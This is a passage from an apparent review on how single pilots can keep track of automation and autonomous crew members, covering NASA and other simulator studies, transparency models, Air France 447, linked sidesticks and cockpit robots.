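Ligda and colleagues warn that the tools could create a false sense of shared understanding. Two pilots who know they are looking at the same chart may assume they also agree about what it means. Earlier studies found that pilots with similar experience could interpret identical cues differently and reach different decisions. For example, one pilot might see a line of storms as a reason to wait, while the other sees it as a reason to divert. If each assumes the other has drawn the same conclusion from the map, neither may mention it. Ligda and colleagues also worry that step-by-step updates on the display might encourage pilots to sum up a series of actions in a few ambiguous words.

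The warning is a hypothesis, since nobody tested the pilots' understanding directly, but something very similar happened in another NASA simulation. In *Quantifying Pilot Contribution to Flight Safety during Hydraulic Systems Failure*, Kramer, Etherington and colleagues had some first officers fly a Boeing 737 while the captain rested, unable to see or hear what was happening. One of the aircraft's hydraulic systems then failed, and the captain came back two minutes after the alert. In one crew, the first officer had the right checklist open in his lap, and the captain agreed with the diagnosis. But the first officer did not say where to begin, and the captain started at the list of equipment that no longer worked. As a result, the crew never turned off the hydraulic pumps or switched on the standby rudder system. The electric pump would have kept overheating until it burned out or started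 a fire.

Both pilots had the same checklist and knew what had failed, but they did not both know how much of the checklist remained. A captain who had watched the first officer work through it from the beginning would probably have known. This was one crew out of six, and the captain had missed the speech as well as the gestures, so it is unclear from this case which mattered more.

Displays are better at bringing a newcomer up to date on the aircraft. In a later NASA study, which Johnson describes, some ground operators had been following a flight before they had to help and others had not. The researchers found no evidence that following the flight beforehand affected the operators' workload, or their situation awareness once they had started to assist. A good display can apparently substitute for having watched the aircraft beforehand. The hydraulic failure suggests that the display should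 also show what the other crew member has already done about the problem.

### Flying with nobody in the other seat

Separated pilots can still talk to each other, but other experiments removed the second pilot altogether, along with that pilot's voice, checking and help with tasks. In *From Crewed to Single-Pilot Operations* (Faulhaber, 2019), 14 pilots flew short approaches by hand in an Airbus A320 simulator, both with a pilot monitoring and alone. Each pilot flew in calm air, in turbulence and with an engine fire.

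In calm air, pilots rated their overall workload at about 38 on a scale from 0 to 100, whether they flew alone or with a colleague. With the engine fire, the ratings averaged 50.3 with a colleague and 56.9 alone. Flying alone had no statistically significant effect on overall workload, but it significantly raised two parts of the rating, time pressure (from 40.83 to 49.05) and frustration (from 30.24 to 38.33).

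When flying alone, nine of the 14 pilots talked to themselves or called out each step of the landing checklist, and some made the same callouts they would have made to a colleague. When a distracted pilot forgot the checklist in the two-pilot flights, the pilot monitoring reminded them. One pilot flying alone forgot to lower the landing gear, mistook the gear warning for the fire alarm and realised only just before touchdown. Four pilots carried out the whole engine-fire procedure when they had a colleague, but skipped or abandoned it when alone. One pilot said it would be risky to do it with nobody watching.

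Pilots also looked at different things when flying alone. Faulhaber, Friedrich and Kapol (2020), in *Absence of Pilot Monitoring Affects Scanning Behavior of Pilot Flying*, used eye tracking in the same kind of simulator to compare approaches with and without a second pilot. Without one, pilots spent significantly more time on the secondary instruments and less on the primary ones, which show basics such as attitude and airspeed. They also switched more often between the instruments and the view outside, and each look outside was shorter. Faulhaber and Friedrich (2019), in *Eye-Tracking Metrics as an Indicator of Workload in Commercial Single-Pilot Operations*, similarly found more frequent fixations, shorter looks and more switching, which fits the reports of time pressure. The three papers describe very similar experiments, possibly the same flights, so they should not count as three independent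 confirmations.

The most likely explanation is that the pilot monitoring normally watches some of the secondary instruments and speaks up when something needs attention. Without that help, the pilot flying has to check them too. The experiments therefore show the effect of losing a colleague's work as well as the sight of the colleague. A display of the second pilot's actions would not have helped these pilots, because they needed someone or something to do that work. Faulhaber and colleagues discuss head-up displays, augmented-reality glasses, interfaces that use several senses and more advanced automation as possible remedies.

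A second crew member also catches mistakes with the autopilot. Kramer and colleagues had six pilots handle the hydraulic failure alone. All six landed safely, but two of them lost track of what the aircraft was doing. One captain meant to hold altitude, selected the wrong mode and lost almost 2,000 feet in 20 seconds before noticing. Another pilot was busy with the checklists when the aircraft began a descent he had not expected. It lost 12,000 feet in almost ten minutes before he re-engaged the autopilot.

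### From a remote colleague to software

Nobody in these experiments flew with an autonomous crew member, but some of the findings should still apply to one. According to the Chinese review, a separated pilot may be unable to tell who is flying or whether a command has been entered. A pilot flying with software would need to know the same things. NASA's indicators could also work with software almost unchanged, because they showed changes to the settings and did not depend on a person making them. The rule that whoever takes over the flying must accept it would be just as useful with software.

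A first officer takes a moment to turn a knob, and the arrow is visible while the knob is moving. Software can change the speed, heading and altitude at once, so the arrows would flash by or never appear unless the designer slowed the software down or displayed the planned changes first. The video feed has no direct equivalent for software, because there is nothing to film.

A remote first officer also has the same training as the captain, so the captain can guess much of what the first officer is doing. The captain can hear hesitation in a reply, too. Ligda and colleagues expected more misunderstandings between people from different professions, such as a pilot and a specialist on the ground. By the same reasoning, the false sense of shared understanding may be a greater danger with software, which can display the captain's chart perfectly and still use it in a way no pilot would expect.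 In later work on human-autonomy teaming, NASA researchers accordingly called for machines that show their reasons as well as their actions, and that let the pilot negotiate with them.

The scanning results suggest that software could help most by taking over the second pilot's checks. But this relieves the pilot flying only if that pilot doesn't feel obliged to repeat them, and every new indicator adds something to look at. The software could announce its actions aloud instead, but NASA's pilots were already asking for fewer announcements when they had only one human colleague to keep track of.

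## Deciding which of the machine's actions to show

A human first officer makes hundreds of small corrections during a flight and usually mentions only the few that seemed odd. Software can report everything it does or nothing, so a designer has to decide in advance what to tell the pilot. NASA's separated pilots already found it too much to hear every change of speed, heading and altitude announced. The designer has to decide what to report before choosing between a moving lever, a robot arm and a symbol on a screen.

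### Automation that works in silence

In *The "Problem" of Automation*, the cognitive scientist Donald Norman (1989) imagines a captain who hands over control, first to an autopilot and then to a first officer flying by hand. From the captain's point of view, the flying is automated in both cases. If an engine slowly loses power, both will compensate, but the first officer will probably say something like "I seem to be correcting this thing more and more". The autopilot will keep correcting without alerting the captain until it can't correct any further.

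In 1985, the outer right engine of a China Airlines Boeing 747 gradually lost power. The autopilot held the aircraft steady until it could no longer compensate, and the crew then had no time to find the cause. The aircraft rolled and dived 31,500 feet before they recovered it.

In another of Norman's cases, an airliner was leaking fuel at 35,000 feet, and the autopilot was countering the growing imbalance by turning the control wheel. The second officer noticed that the level in one tank was falling although all the engines were supposed to be drawing from another. The captain saw that the wheel was cocked to the right only after hearing this, though all three crew members could have seen it earlier. When Norman took part in an informal re-enactment in a NASA simulator, the second officer again missed the wheel, despite having read the report of the original incident.

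The wheel was therefore a cue that the crew could see but had no particular reason to look at. A complete log of the machine's actions would not have helped much either, because each small turn of the wheel was correct and unimportant. The crew needed to know that the corrections were adding up in one direction.

Norman's third case involved no automation. In 1979, a commuter aircraft crashed on Cape Cod after the captain became incapacitated, possibly by a heart attack. The first officer had called out that the approach was too low and got no reply, but this captain hardly ever replied. Norman uses the case to argue that the problem is missing feedback, whether a person or a machine is flying. The case also weakens his thought experiment a little, because it shows that a human pilot can be as uninformative as an autopilot. The talkative first officer in the thought experiment is Norman's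 prediction of how a good colleague would behave. He planned an experiment to test it, but the paper reports no results.

Norman explains more convincingly why the feedback is missing. A designer asked to build a device that keeps the aircraft level has finished once the aircraft stays level, and the device works without a display. Adding alarms afterwards is a poor remedy, because each one usually sounds at a single fixed threshold, and many are unreliable. Norman also warns against software that comments on everything, like a "back-seat driver". He thought it would be easy to program a warning for any one known problem, such as increasing compensation, but that nobody knew how to make software notice discrepancies in general. Software is much better at this now than in 1989, but it is still difficult to decide which discrepancies deserve the pilot's attention, and when.

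### Knowing what the automation is set to do

Pilots can also lose track of automation that is working as designed. Autopilots and flight management computers have modes, which are settings that determine what they control and how. In one descent mode, for example, the automation may use engine power to hold speed, while in another it leaves the engines at idle and holds speed by lowering the nose. Mode awareness means knowing which mode is active and what the automation will do in it.

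Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, describe how a mode change contributed to an airliner crash at Bangalore. The pilot put the aircraft into OPEN DESCENT mode, apparently without realising it. Two of the three ways to enter this mode involved pulling a knob, but the third required only selecting a lower altitude while the aircraft was levelling off at the previous one. Because the aircraft was within 200 feet of its old target, selecting a new altitude also changed the mode. The engines went to idle, and the automation put the aircraft into a steep descent to maintain speed. The crew discovered the mode change only 10 seconds before impact, too late to recover.

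A display that reported "new target altitude selected" would have been accurate but left out the dangerous effect. When one action has two effects, the pilot needs to know about the one they didn't ask for. Modes can also change without any pilot action, for instance when the aircraft reaches a programmed altitude or the automation steps in to prevent an unsafe configuration.

Sarter and Woods tested mode awareness by having 20 airline pilots fly a mission in a part-task simulator, which reproduces only some of the cockpit's functions. During an aborted takeoff, 65 per cent did not disconnect the autothrottle because they did not realise it was controlling the engines. Only four pilots handled the automation completely correctly, and one of those said he was just trying to follow the procedure. Only five of the 20 knew when to expect the indication that the go-around mode, used to abandon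 a landing, was available. Some pilots entered a new target without activating a mode to pursue it, and were surprised when nothing happened, though a human colleague would have understood what they wanted.

The scenario was full of events chosen to expose such gaps, so these figures show what pilots were missing but not how often pilots lose track on an ordinary flight. Sarter and Woods quote three questions that the researcher Earl Wiener heard most often on automated flight decks: what is it doing, why is it doing that, and what will it do next? They add a fourth, about how the crew got into the current mode. To answer that one, the crew needs a record of recent changes as well as a display of the current state.

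### Three levels of transparency

Transparency is how far an interface lets the pilot see what the machine is doing, why, and what it will do next. The most widely used way of dividing it up is the situation awareness-based agent transparency model, which Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, developed at the US Army Research Laboratory. It has three levels, which correspond closely to Wiener's questions. Suppose an autonomous crew member begins a descent earlier than the pilot expected:

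1. Level 1 covers the machine's current state, goals, intentions and proposed actions. Here, the machine is descending now in order to cross the next waypoint at 9,000 feet.
2. Level 2 covers its reasoning, including the constraints it took into account. The tailwind is stronger than forecast, so the aircraft needs more distance to descend.
3. Level 3 covers the projected outcome, the likelihood of success and any uncertainty. The aircraft should reach 9,000 feet three miles before the waypoint, but will arrive too high if the wind increases much further.

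The model borrows the three levels of situation awareness (perceiving, understanding and projecting), but it describes what the interface provides, not what the pilot has understood. A pilot can look at a level 3 display without forming any expectation of what will happen. The levels also depend less on each other than those of situation awareness do. Chen and colleagues point out that someone in a hurry may need only the proposed action and its likely result. During an automatic manoeuvre to avoid another aircraft, for example, the pilot needs to know which way their own aircraft is turning and whether it will miss the other one, and can get the explanation afterwards.

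Chen and colleagues want transparency to help people accept the machine's correct suggestions and override its mistakes, so a good interface should make people trust an unreliable machine less. Chen and colleagues also expect extra information to add to workload, because someone has to read it. Software can offset some of this by calculating outcomes the person would otherwise have to work out, and designers can combine related information in one display.

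Researchers also ask that a machine partner be observable, predictable and directable, meaning that a pilot should be able to see what it is doing, anticipate what it will do next and change what it does. The transparency model mostly covers the first two. To direct the machine, the pilot also needs controls and enough warning to use them. A message that appears as an engine shuts down shows the pilot what the machine is doing, but too late to change it. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2021), a report for the US Air Force's research laboratory, similarly concludes that people and AI together will not outperform either alone unless the people can understand and predict the AI and control it in time.

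*Autonomy and Interdependence in Human-Agent-Robot Teams* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment that shows what can happen when designers make a machine more autonomous without showing more of its actions. Twenty-four students at Delft University of Technology each worked with a software partner to collect coloured blocks from simulated rooms and deliver them in a set order. Neither partner could see the other. The software made no mistakes, but it reported only when it had finished a task. Across four conditions, the students handed more and more of the decisions to the software.

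As the software's autonomy increased, the students found it less demanding to work with (χ² = 34.2, where anything above 7.8 was significant) but felt less aware of what it was doing and would do next (χ² = 49.7). At the highest level, the two partners more often wasted work by holding blocks of the same colour, and the software got in the student's way more often. Johnson and colleagues had predicted that the most autonomous partner would not produce the best team performance, and they note that 83 per cent of students were faster in some other condition. With four conditions, however, chance alone would give 75 per cent, and the differences in completion time were not significant. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that students felt less aware, but not that the most autonomous software slowed the team. The software did not report more in any condition, so the experiment cannot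 show how much better information would have helped.

### Whether more transparency helps

Direct tests of transparency have had mixed results, and hardly any were done in cockpits. *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency For Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness*, a summary of simulation experiments by the model's developers, reports that people consistently performed tasks better as the machine became more transparent. One of the systems was a simulated robot that accompanies an infantry squad.

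Ship navigation is closer to aviation, because a professional supervises a machine that steers. For *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues asked 34 navigators to interpret information from an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and groundings. Van de Merwe's dissertation, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, reports that transparency affected situation awareness and task performance but not mental workload. However, the navigators' job was to interpret what the system displayed, and a pilot would have to do that while also flying, talking to controllers and running checklists.

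Transparency can also bias people towards agreeing with advice, as Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) note in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*. In their experiment, participants chose the best uncrewed vehicle for each mission and could accept or reject the automation's advice. Greater transparency made them more accurate, but telling them how confident the automation was did not. This second result fits poorly with the transparency model, which includes uncertainty in level 3. Even when transparency makes people better at telling good advice from bad, they can still accept more of both. In a cockpit, the worst case would be a pilot accepting a mistaken proposal because its explanation was persuasive.

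Air traffic controllers who watched two experimental systems reacted in almost the opposite way. In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026) showed them Hawk, which follows rules, and Falcon, which optimises plans for many aircraft together. Both systems highlighted the other aircraft influencing a decision, and Falcon also displayed its full plans. The highlighting let the controllers diagnose mistakes. They saw, for example, that Hawk was treating a faster aircraft catching up with a slower one as a problem when the difference was only 12 knots, "which is basically nothing". They became more negative as they watched a system repeat an error. Chen and colleagues say trust should work this way, though it might disappoint a developer hoping for acceptance.

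The controllers valued Falcon's plans but found them "a lot to interpret". Procter and colleagues describe these findings as preliminary, and they did not measure workload. The comment still illustrates a problem that a workload questionnaire could miss, because people who find a display too complicated can stop reading it.

The most relevant test involved a NASA tool that recommended airports for a diversion. Users on the ground could adjust the weighting it gave to different factors, but they could not tell whether it was giving priority to weather, distance or time. One said he had relied more on his own judgement as a result. The researchers then gave each type of problem its own preset weighting and displayed it on sliders, which users could move to see how the recommendations changed. *Human-Automation Teaming*, by Battiste, Lachter and colleagues, describes how 12 airline pilots used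 a version of the tool in a flight simulator, with and without the new features. The pilots clearly preferred having the features, but their ratings of situation awareness, workload and trust did not differ. The features also included ways of delegating tasks and a system of alerts, so even better ratings would not have shown that visible reasoning was responsible.

These experiments support showing the machine's reasoning when a person has to judge a proposal, but they give much weaker support for showing all of it all the time.

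### What the published requirements ask for

Tokadlı and Dorneich's *Comparison and synthesis of two aerospace case studies to develop human-autonomy teaming* derives 36 requirements for autonomous crew members from 12 recent papers and the pair's own case studies of single-pilot flying and a simulated Mars station. The requirements cover teaming, the machine's capabilities, task allocation, the interface and training, but only a few directly concern cues.

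The human and the machine must monitor each other's actions and performance. The pilot might catch the effects of a failed sensor, while the machine follows the pilot's progress through a procedure. To judge the machine's performance, the pilot has to know the machine's goal. A pilot who sees only that the speed is falling cannot tell whether the machine is slowing the aircraft deliberately or failing to maintain speed.

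The interface must also show the machine's state and the reasoning behind its actions, decisions and changes to the operation. Idle software can look like crashed software, and showing the machine's state would help with this if the cues distinguished between working, waiting and failed. The requirement to show reasoning is too broad if taken literally. A pilot does not need a reason for every small correction, and Falcon's plans suggest what might happen if the machine gave one each time.

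Checklists and procedures must show which tasks the crew members share. NASA's ground station listed the person's tasks in white and the software's in blue. These colours show who is responsible for a task, but the pilot also needs to know whether it is done. In NASA's simulated hydraulic failure, the captain had the right checklist but did not know how much of it remained.

The remaining requirements cover reallocating tasks between the pilot and the machine. The interface must show some of the triggers, such as high workload or a change in a system's state. The machine may change the allocation before or during a task, but it must notify the pilot, either to get approval or just to keep the pilot aware. Tokadlı and Dorneich do not specify which changes need approval.

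Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues (2026) describe one possible approach in *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control*, a paper from a European project. Their assistant has three modes. In the first, it only monitors and informs. In the second, it recommends an action and waits for the controller to confirm. In the third, it starts the action and notifies the controller, who can veto it. The mode depends on traffic, task load and the controller's estimated readiness, and the display shows who owns each task. The assistant handles only non-critical tasks, so the design does not establish when a machine should act first in the cockpit. The researchers developed it through workshops with controllers, and the paper does not test whether it improves performance.

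Tokadlı and Dorneich deliberately wrote their requirements to specify what is needed, not how to provide it. A small status light and a full-sized robot could both meet the requirement for cues to the machine's state, but a pilot would learn very different things from them. The requirements also don't prioritize information for when there is too much to show. Tokadlı and Dorneich call for more work to verify and validate them and to test them in realistic missions. For now, they are a useful checklist of things a designer might forget, but there is no evidence that a system meeting all 36 would keep a pilot aware.

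### Four actions during one descent

The following invented example shows how a designer might set priorities. A single pilot is flying with an autonomous crew member. The aircraft is descending through 12,000 feet at 2,000 feet per minute, and air traffic control has cleared it to 8,000 feet. Within a short period, the machine changes the target altitude, retunes a radio, balances the fuel between the tanks and proposes a new route around a storm.

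| Machine's action | Effect on the flight path | Visibility on existing instruments | Time to catch an error | Change of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes the target altitude | Direct | The new number is visible, but the change is easy to miss | About two minutes if it sets 6,000 feet by mistake | None, if the pilot has already delegated altitude changes |
| Retunes a radio | None directly | The frequency is visible on the radio panel | Until someone needs to make or hear a call | Possibly, if the machine will also answer calls |
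| Balances the fuel | Little at first | Quantities and valves may be on a page that is not open | Usually many minutes, but less if there is a leak | None |
| Proposes a reroute | None until the pilot accepts it and control approves | Invisible unless the machine displays it | Until the aircraft reaches the point where the routes divide | The pilot now has a decision to make |

The target altitude should have the most prominent cue. The pilot should see the old and new values, the clearance the machine is acting on and any change of mode, preferably before the new value takes effect. The machine doesn't need to give a reason if the new value matches the clearance. If the aircraft were already levelling off, the mode would matter even more, as it did at Bangalore.

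Fuel balancing needs a cue even though it has little effect on the flight path, because successful balancing removes the symptom that might have alerted the pilot to a problem. Ranking the machine's actions only by their effect on the flight path would therefore repeat the mistake Norman describes. If a leak caused the imbalance, the machine may also be sending good fuel towards the leak. The pilot doesn't need a cue for every valve movement but does need to know how much fuel the machine has moved, whether it is moving more than usual and whether the total is falling faster than the engines are burning it.

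The reroute needs the fullest explanation, since the pilot has to judge it. All three levels of transparency are useful: the proposed route, the reason for it, and the expected arrival time and fuel, with the uncertainty in the storm's movement. The reroute can usually wait until the pilot has checked the altitude. For the radio, the new frequency and a brief sign that it has changed are probably enough, unless the machine is also taking over the conversation with air traffic control. The pilot must then know who will answer the next call, or both the pilot and the machine may stay silent.

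The same action can need different cues on different flights. In *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming*, Verhagen (2026) found in simulated tasks that the effects of transparency and explanations depended on how much the person and the machine relied on each other's work. A pilot who has delegated the radio completely may need a cue only when something goes wrong. If the pilot is still making the calls and the machine changes the frequency without showing it, the next call could go to the wrong controller.

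## Physical cues: moving controls and robot gestures

The most direct way to show pilots the machine actions they need to keep track of is to move something in the cockpit. The software can move the lever or stick that a human colleague would have used, or a robot in the other seat can reach for it. Aircraft makers have disagreed about moving controls since the 1980s. Researchers have tested them in simulators, but mostly to find out how well one human pilot can follow another. Robots in the pilot's seat are newer, and most of the work on them has been about whether they can operate the aircraft at all.

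### Controls that move and controls that stay still

In a Boeing 737, a rod links the two control columns, so when one pilot pulls back, the other pilot's column moves too. The Boeing 777 is a fly-by-wire aircraft, in which computers pass the pilots' commands to the control surfaces as electrical signals. Its columns don't need to move when the autopilot is flying, but Boeing added motors that move them so the pilots can see and feel the autopilot's commands.

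Airbus made the opposite choice for the A320, which entered service in 1988. Each pilot has a small spring-loaded sidestick that stays still when the other pilot or the autopilot is flying. Wolfert (2024) explains in *The Effects of Haptic Feedback on a Pilot Monitoring's Performance* that a mechanical link between the sticks would have added friction and slack, and that a single fault in it could have affected both. Small sidesticks also leave a clear view of the instruments.

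Manufacturers have since developed active sidesticks, which contain motors that can imitate the rod electronically, so a stick can now be both small and linked. Gulfstream's G500 business jet, Embraer's KC-390 military transport and the Russian MC-21 airliner all have them.

| Control | What moves when the other pilot gives a command | What moves when the automation gives a command |
|---|---|---|
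| Linked columns (Boeing 737 and 777) | Both columns | Both columns |
| Passive sidesticks (Airbus A320) | Only the other pilot's stick | Neither stick |
| Active sidesticks | Both sticks, if the designer links them | Both sticks, if the designer connects the autopilot to them |
| Moving thrust levers (Boeing airliners) | The levers, which the pilots share | The levers |
| Fixed thrust levers (Airbus A320) | The levers, which the pilots share | Nothing |

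### Thrust levers

On a Boeing, motors slide the thrust levers forward and back as the autothrottle changes engine power. On an A320, the pilot normally leaves the levers in one notch after takeoff while the software varies the power. The crew can read the power on a display, but the position of the levers doesn't show whether the engines are at idle.

In an experiment described in *Pilot performance in automated cockpits*, eight recently licensed pilots tried both designs in a moving simulator. With moving levers, they typically detected problems sooner and felt more certain about how much thrust they had, and they preferred that design after flying with it. The researchers were surprised that a lever that stayed still when the pilot expected it to move was also a strong cue. Human crews use inaction in a similar way, as when a commander notices that a colleague hasn't answered the radio.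 The researchers suggest that the levers were most useful for confirming changes the pilot already had in mind, and less useful for drawing attention to unexpected ones.

Airline pilots who had flown the A320 saw advantages in both fixed and moving thrust levers. *British Airways Airbus A320 Pilots' Autothrust Survey* (Last and Alder, 1991) found that fixed levers were better for engaging autothrust and selecting standard power settings, while moving levers were better for disengaging it and following what it was doing. British Airways concluded that designers of a future aircraft should consider combining the two, with levers that move between idle and climb power but keep the A320's notches.

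The aircraft that crashed at Bangalore was an A320, so its levers didn't move when the automation took the engines to idle. The crew might have noticed if the levers had slid back. But a moving lever is a poor warning when the wrong action looks the same as the right one. In 2009, a faulty altimeter reading made the autothrottle of a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737 pull the levers back to idle as it approached Amsterdam, and the crew failed to notice. They were trying to slow down anyway, so the movement matched what they expected, and they realised too late that the power was not coming back.

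### Air France 447

The best-known argument for linked sticks comes from the crash of an Air France Airbus A330 on 1 June 2009. The aircraft was crossing the Atlantic at night when ice crystals blocked its airspeed probes and the autopilot disconnected. The captain was resting, and two co-pilots were at the controls. The pilot flying pulled the nose up sharply and kept applying nose-up commands. The aircraft climbed, stalled and fell into the ocean, killing all 228 people on board.

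The investigators noted that one pilot cannot easily observe the other's sidestick inputs, and that flying in cloud at night made the aircraft's attitude harder to follow. The pilot flying never said what he was trying to achieve. The pilot monitoring, who had turned to the failure messages, was at first unaware of the climb. He later worked it out from the instruments and told his colleague to go down. The pilot flying then lowered the nose a little, but not enough to stop the climb. The investigators think the pilot monitoring probably took this as a sign that the problem was being corrected, and he went back to the failure.

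Less than a minute before the impact, the pilot flying mentioned that he had been holding the stick back for some time. A linked stick could have been very useful at that moment, because it would have shown the other pilot whether he was still pulling.

Linked sticks might not have saved the aircraft. The crew had never practised flying it manually at high altitude, no message identified the airspeed failure, and the stall warning stopped when the measured speed became very low and started again when the nose came down. The investigators also described a missing cue unrelated to the second pilot. On a conventional aircraft, a pilot approaching a stall has to pull the stick further back, so the stick's position is a clue to the danger. The A330 had entered a control mode in which the aircraft could stall without anyone moving the stick.

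### Experiments with linked sticks

Wolfert tested linked sticks with 20 airline pilots in an A320 simulator. An Airbus instructor acted as the pilot flying and sometimes deliberately failed to flare (raise the nose just before touchdown to soften the landing). The participants were monitoring and had to intervene as they would at their own airline. Each experienced this mistake once with linked sticks and once with unlinked ones.

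| Result | Linked sticks | Unlinked sticks |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots who spoke up | 15 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Pilots who took control | 16 of 20 | 9 of 20, five of them incorrectly |
| Average time left before touchdown when they took control | 1.68 s | 0.56 s |
| Average force of the landing | 2.05 g | 2.71 g |
| Landings above the aircraft's 2.6 g limit | 3 of 20 | 13 of 20 |

These large differences combine two benefits of a linked stick, which lets the pilot feel the other's mistake and correct it simply by moving the stick. With unlinked sticks, a pilot has to press a button to take over completely, and all five incorrect interventions involved forgetting to press it. The spoken interventions are therefore better evidence of awareness, because they didn't depend on the button. The difference in timing is less clear, because Wolfert appears to have counted pilots who never intervened as acting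 at touchdown. The thesis gives the overall success rate with linked sticks as 90 per cent in its summary but 80 per cent in the detailed results, both far above the 10 per cent for unlinked sticks.

Wolfert found a similar pattern at takeoff. When the instructor raised the nose too far, pilots prevented 70 per cent of tailstrikes (the tail hitting the runway) with linked sticks and 20 per cent with unlinked ones.

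A German experiment found no timing advantage from moving sidesticks. In *Influence of Coupled Sidesticks on the Pilot Monitoring's Awareness During Flare*, Uehara and Niedermeier replayed recorded landings to 12 pilots, who monitored each one with a moving stick and with a still one. All 12 considered the movement useful for perceiving the other pilot's commands, and 11 for anticipating what the aircraft would do. Yet when the recorded pilot made a mistake, the monitoring pilots took over earlier with the moving stick in 21 cases and later in 19.

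Uehara and Niedermeier think the pilots kept to their usual procedures, which are based on limits they can read from the instruments, such as a nose-up angle of 7.5 degrees. One pilot said measured values "do not lie", whereas the movement of a stick is subjective. The pilots were used to Airbus sticks and had little time to learn a new cue. They also knew that mistakes were coming. In both conditions they could take over by moving the stick, which removed one of the advantages linked sticks had in Wolfert's experiment. Pilots can apparently feel a mistake without acting on it sooner, at least when they are trained to wait until an instrument shows that a limit has been reached.

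Both experiments relied partly on pilots' own ratings of their awareness. Sampaio's *Electronic Coupled Active Sidesticks in Dual Pilot Helicopters for Instructional Flights* tested awareness more directly. Four pilots acted as instructors in a helicopter simulator, which stopped at random moments and blanked its displays while they answered questions. They correctly answered 14 of 15 questions about what the student was doing with the controls when the sticks were linked, and 6 of 15 when they were not. The difference was much smaller on all the other questions combined, with 64 of 77 correct for linked sticks and 57 for unlinked ones. Linked sticks therefore mainly improved awareness of the student's control movements, which they physically reproduce. Repeated answers from four people are weak statistical evidence, but the effect on the questions about the student's controls is large enough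 to take seriously.

Accident records support the same conclusion, but less convincingly. Wolfert collected official reports on jet airliners from 2009 to 2018. Aircraft with passive sidesticks made about 31 per cent of the flights but had 47.5 per cent of the 40 hard landings and 42 per cent of the 129 tailstrikes. Per flight, they had about twice as many hard landings and about one and a half times as many tailstrikes as aircraft with linked controls. But the aircraft also differ in many other ways, including how their computers interpret a pilot's commands during landing, and the comparison doesn't show how often a monitoring pilot had missed the other's mistake. Wolfert accepts that the cause remains uncertain.

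### The case for separate sticks

Linked controls carry their own risk because two people can fight over them. Sampaio cites accident data in which interference with the controls was the second most common contributing factor when helicopters went out of control during training. The instructor tries to take over while the frightened student holds on.

If the two pilots' controls are not linked, software has to resolve conflicting inputs. An Airbus adds the two commands together unless someone presses the takeover button, so a pilot pushing forward can cancel out a colleague pulling back without either feeling the other's input. Pilots in Sampaio's experiment did not much like using a button, saying that pressing one was not the most intuitive response to an imminent collision.

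Sampaio tested a compromise in which the sticks stayed linked until the two pilots pushed against each other hard enough. With a threshold of 5 to 15 newtons, the link broke by accident and confused the pilots. At 30 newtons or more, the helicopter lurched when the sticks separated. Pilots accepted a threshold of 20 to 25 newtons, roughly the weight of a two-litre bottle of water. They also wanted one pilot to have full control after the sticks separated, because when the software averaged the two sticks, they often couldn't avoid an obstacle or keep the helicopter under control.

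When software moves the stick, the pilot must be able to overpower it, but resting a hand on the stick to follow its movements must not switch the software off. On the Boeing 777, a pilot disconnects the autopilot by moving the controls against it.

### When software moves the stick

All of these stick experiments were about following a person. *Fly-by-Wire Sidestick Controller Evaluation* (Summers, Shannon and colleagues, 1987) tested ways of connecting the sticks to the autopilot as well as to each other, with 62 pilots at NASA. But the best-known results again concern the two pilots. According to Uehara and Niedermeier, the pilot flying reacted fastest to a colleague's intervention when the sticks were linked, and pilots liked how the force conveyed urgency. *Development and Evaluation of Coupling Modes and Haptic Functions* (Binet and Perret, 2022) proposes active sticks for communication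 between the crew and the automatic flight controls.

Large aircraft respond to the stick after a short delay, so a pilot who feels the stick move should get a little warning whether a person or a computer moved it. But the pilot has to be touching the stick or looking at it. Participants in the German experiment kept a hand loosely on theirs because the researchers had asked them to, whereas a pilot in cruise usually has no reason to. Even a control in plain view is easy to overlook, as the turned wheel was in Norman's fuel-leak case.

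A moving control also shows what the software is commanding, but not why. If the stick moves forward, the software may be starting a descent, levelling off after a climb or avoiding another aircraft. A human colleague's movement is just as ambiguous, but the pilot can often guess its purpose from shared training. Many of an autonomous crew member's tasks, such as proposing a new route, don't involve moving a control.

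### Robots in the pilot's seat

When a robot operates the ordinary controls, the pilot can see its hand reaching for a control before the control moves. A motorised lever doesn't provide this cue. Engineers built cockpit robots to automate existing aircraft without rebuilding them, not to give pilots this cue.

DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency, pursued this idea in its Aircrew Labor In-Cockpit Automation System (ALIAS) programme. Aurora Flight Sciences mounted a robot arm in the co-pilot's place, with cameras to read the instruments, and in 2017 it landed a simulated Boeing 737. In the programme's later and better-known work, Sikorsky used no arm and connected its software directly to a helicopter's flight controls. A Black Hawk equipped this way flew with nobody on board in February 2022, and in 2024 DARPA hired Sikorsky to install the system in an experimental Army Black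 Hawk. This version is more practical in many ways, but the pilot can no longer see an arm reach for the controls.

PIBOT, a humanoid robot from the South Korean science and technology university KAIST, sits in the pilot's seat and works the controls with its hands. In *배충식 KAIST 총장, 아이언맨 되다*, the Korean journalist 정 (2026) described it in October 2026 as still in development, shortly before KAIST was due to demonstrate it. Lee (2026), in *Faced with shrinking population, Korea's Navy tests humanoid helmsman*, reported that the South Korean navy put PIBOT at the helm in a ship's bridge simulator in July 2026, where it steered under the direction of an officer from a destroyer. This is closer to crew work than flying alone is, because the officer gives an order and can watch the robot carry it out.

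There appears to be no published test of what a person sitting beside ALIAS or PIBOT learns from its movements. A researcher could run one without much difficulty by stopping the simulator halfway through a reach, as Sampaio did with the sticks, and asking the pilot which control the robot was about to touch.

Pilots would probably use a robot's movements if they could interpret them. Zhang and colleagues reported in 2021 that pilots confirm checklist items by watching the other pilot's body. A robot could support this habit, but only for the items it does by hand. If it flips some switches with a finger and sets others through a data connection, the pilot can't tell whether a motionless robot has finished the item, skipped it or failed.

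### Making a reach easier to interpret

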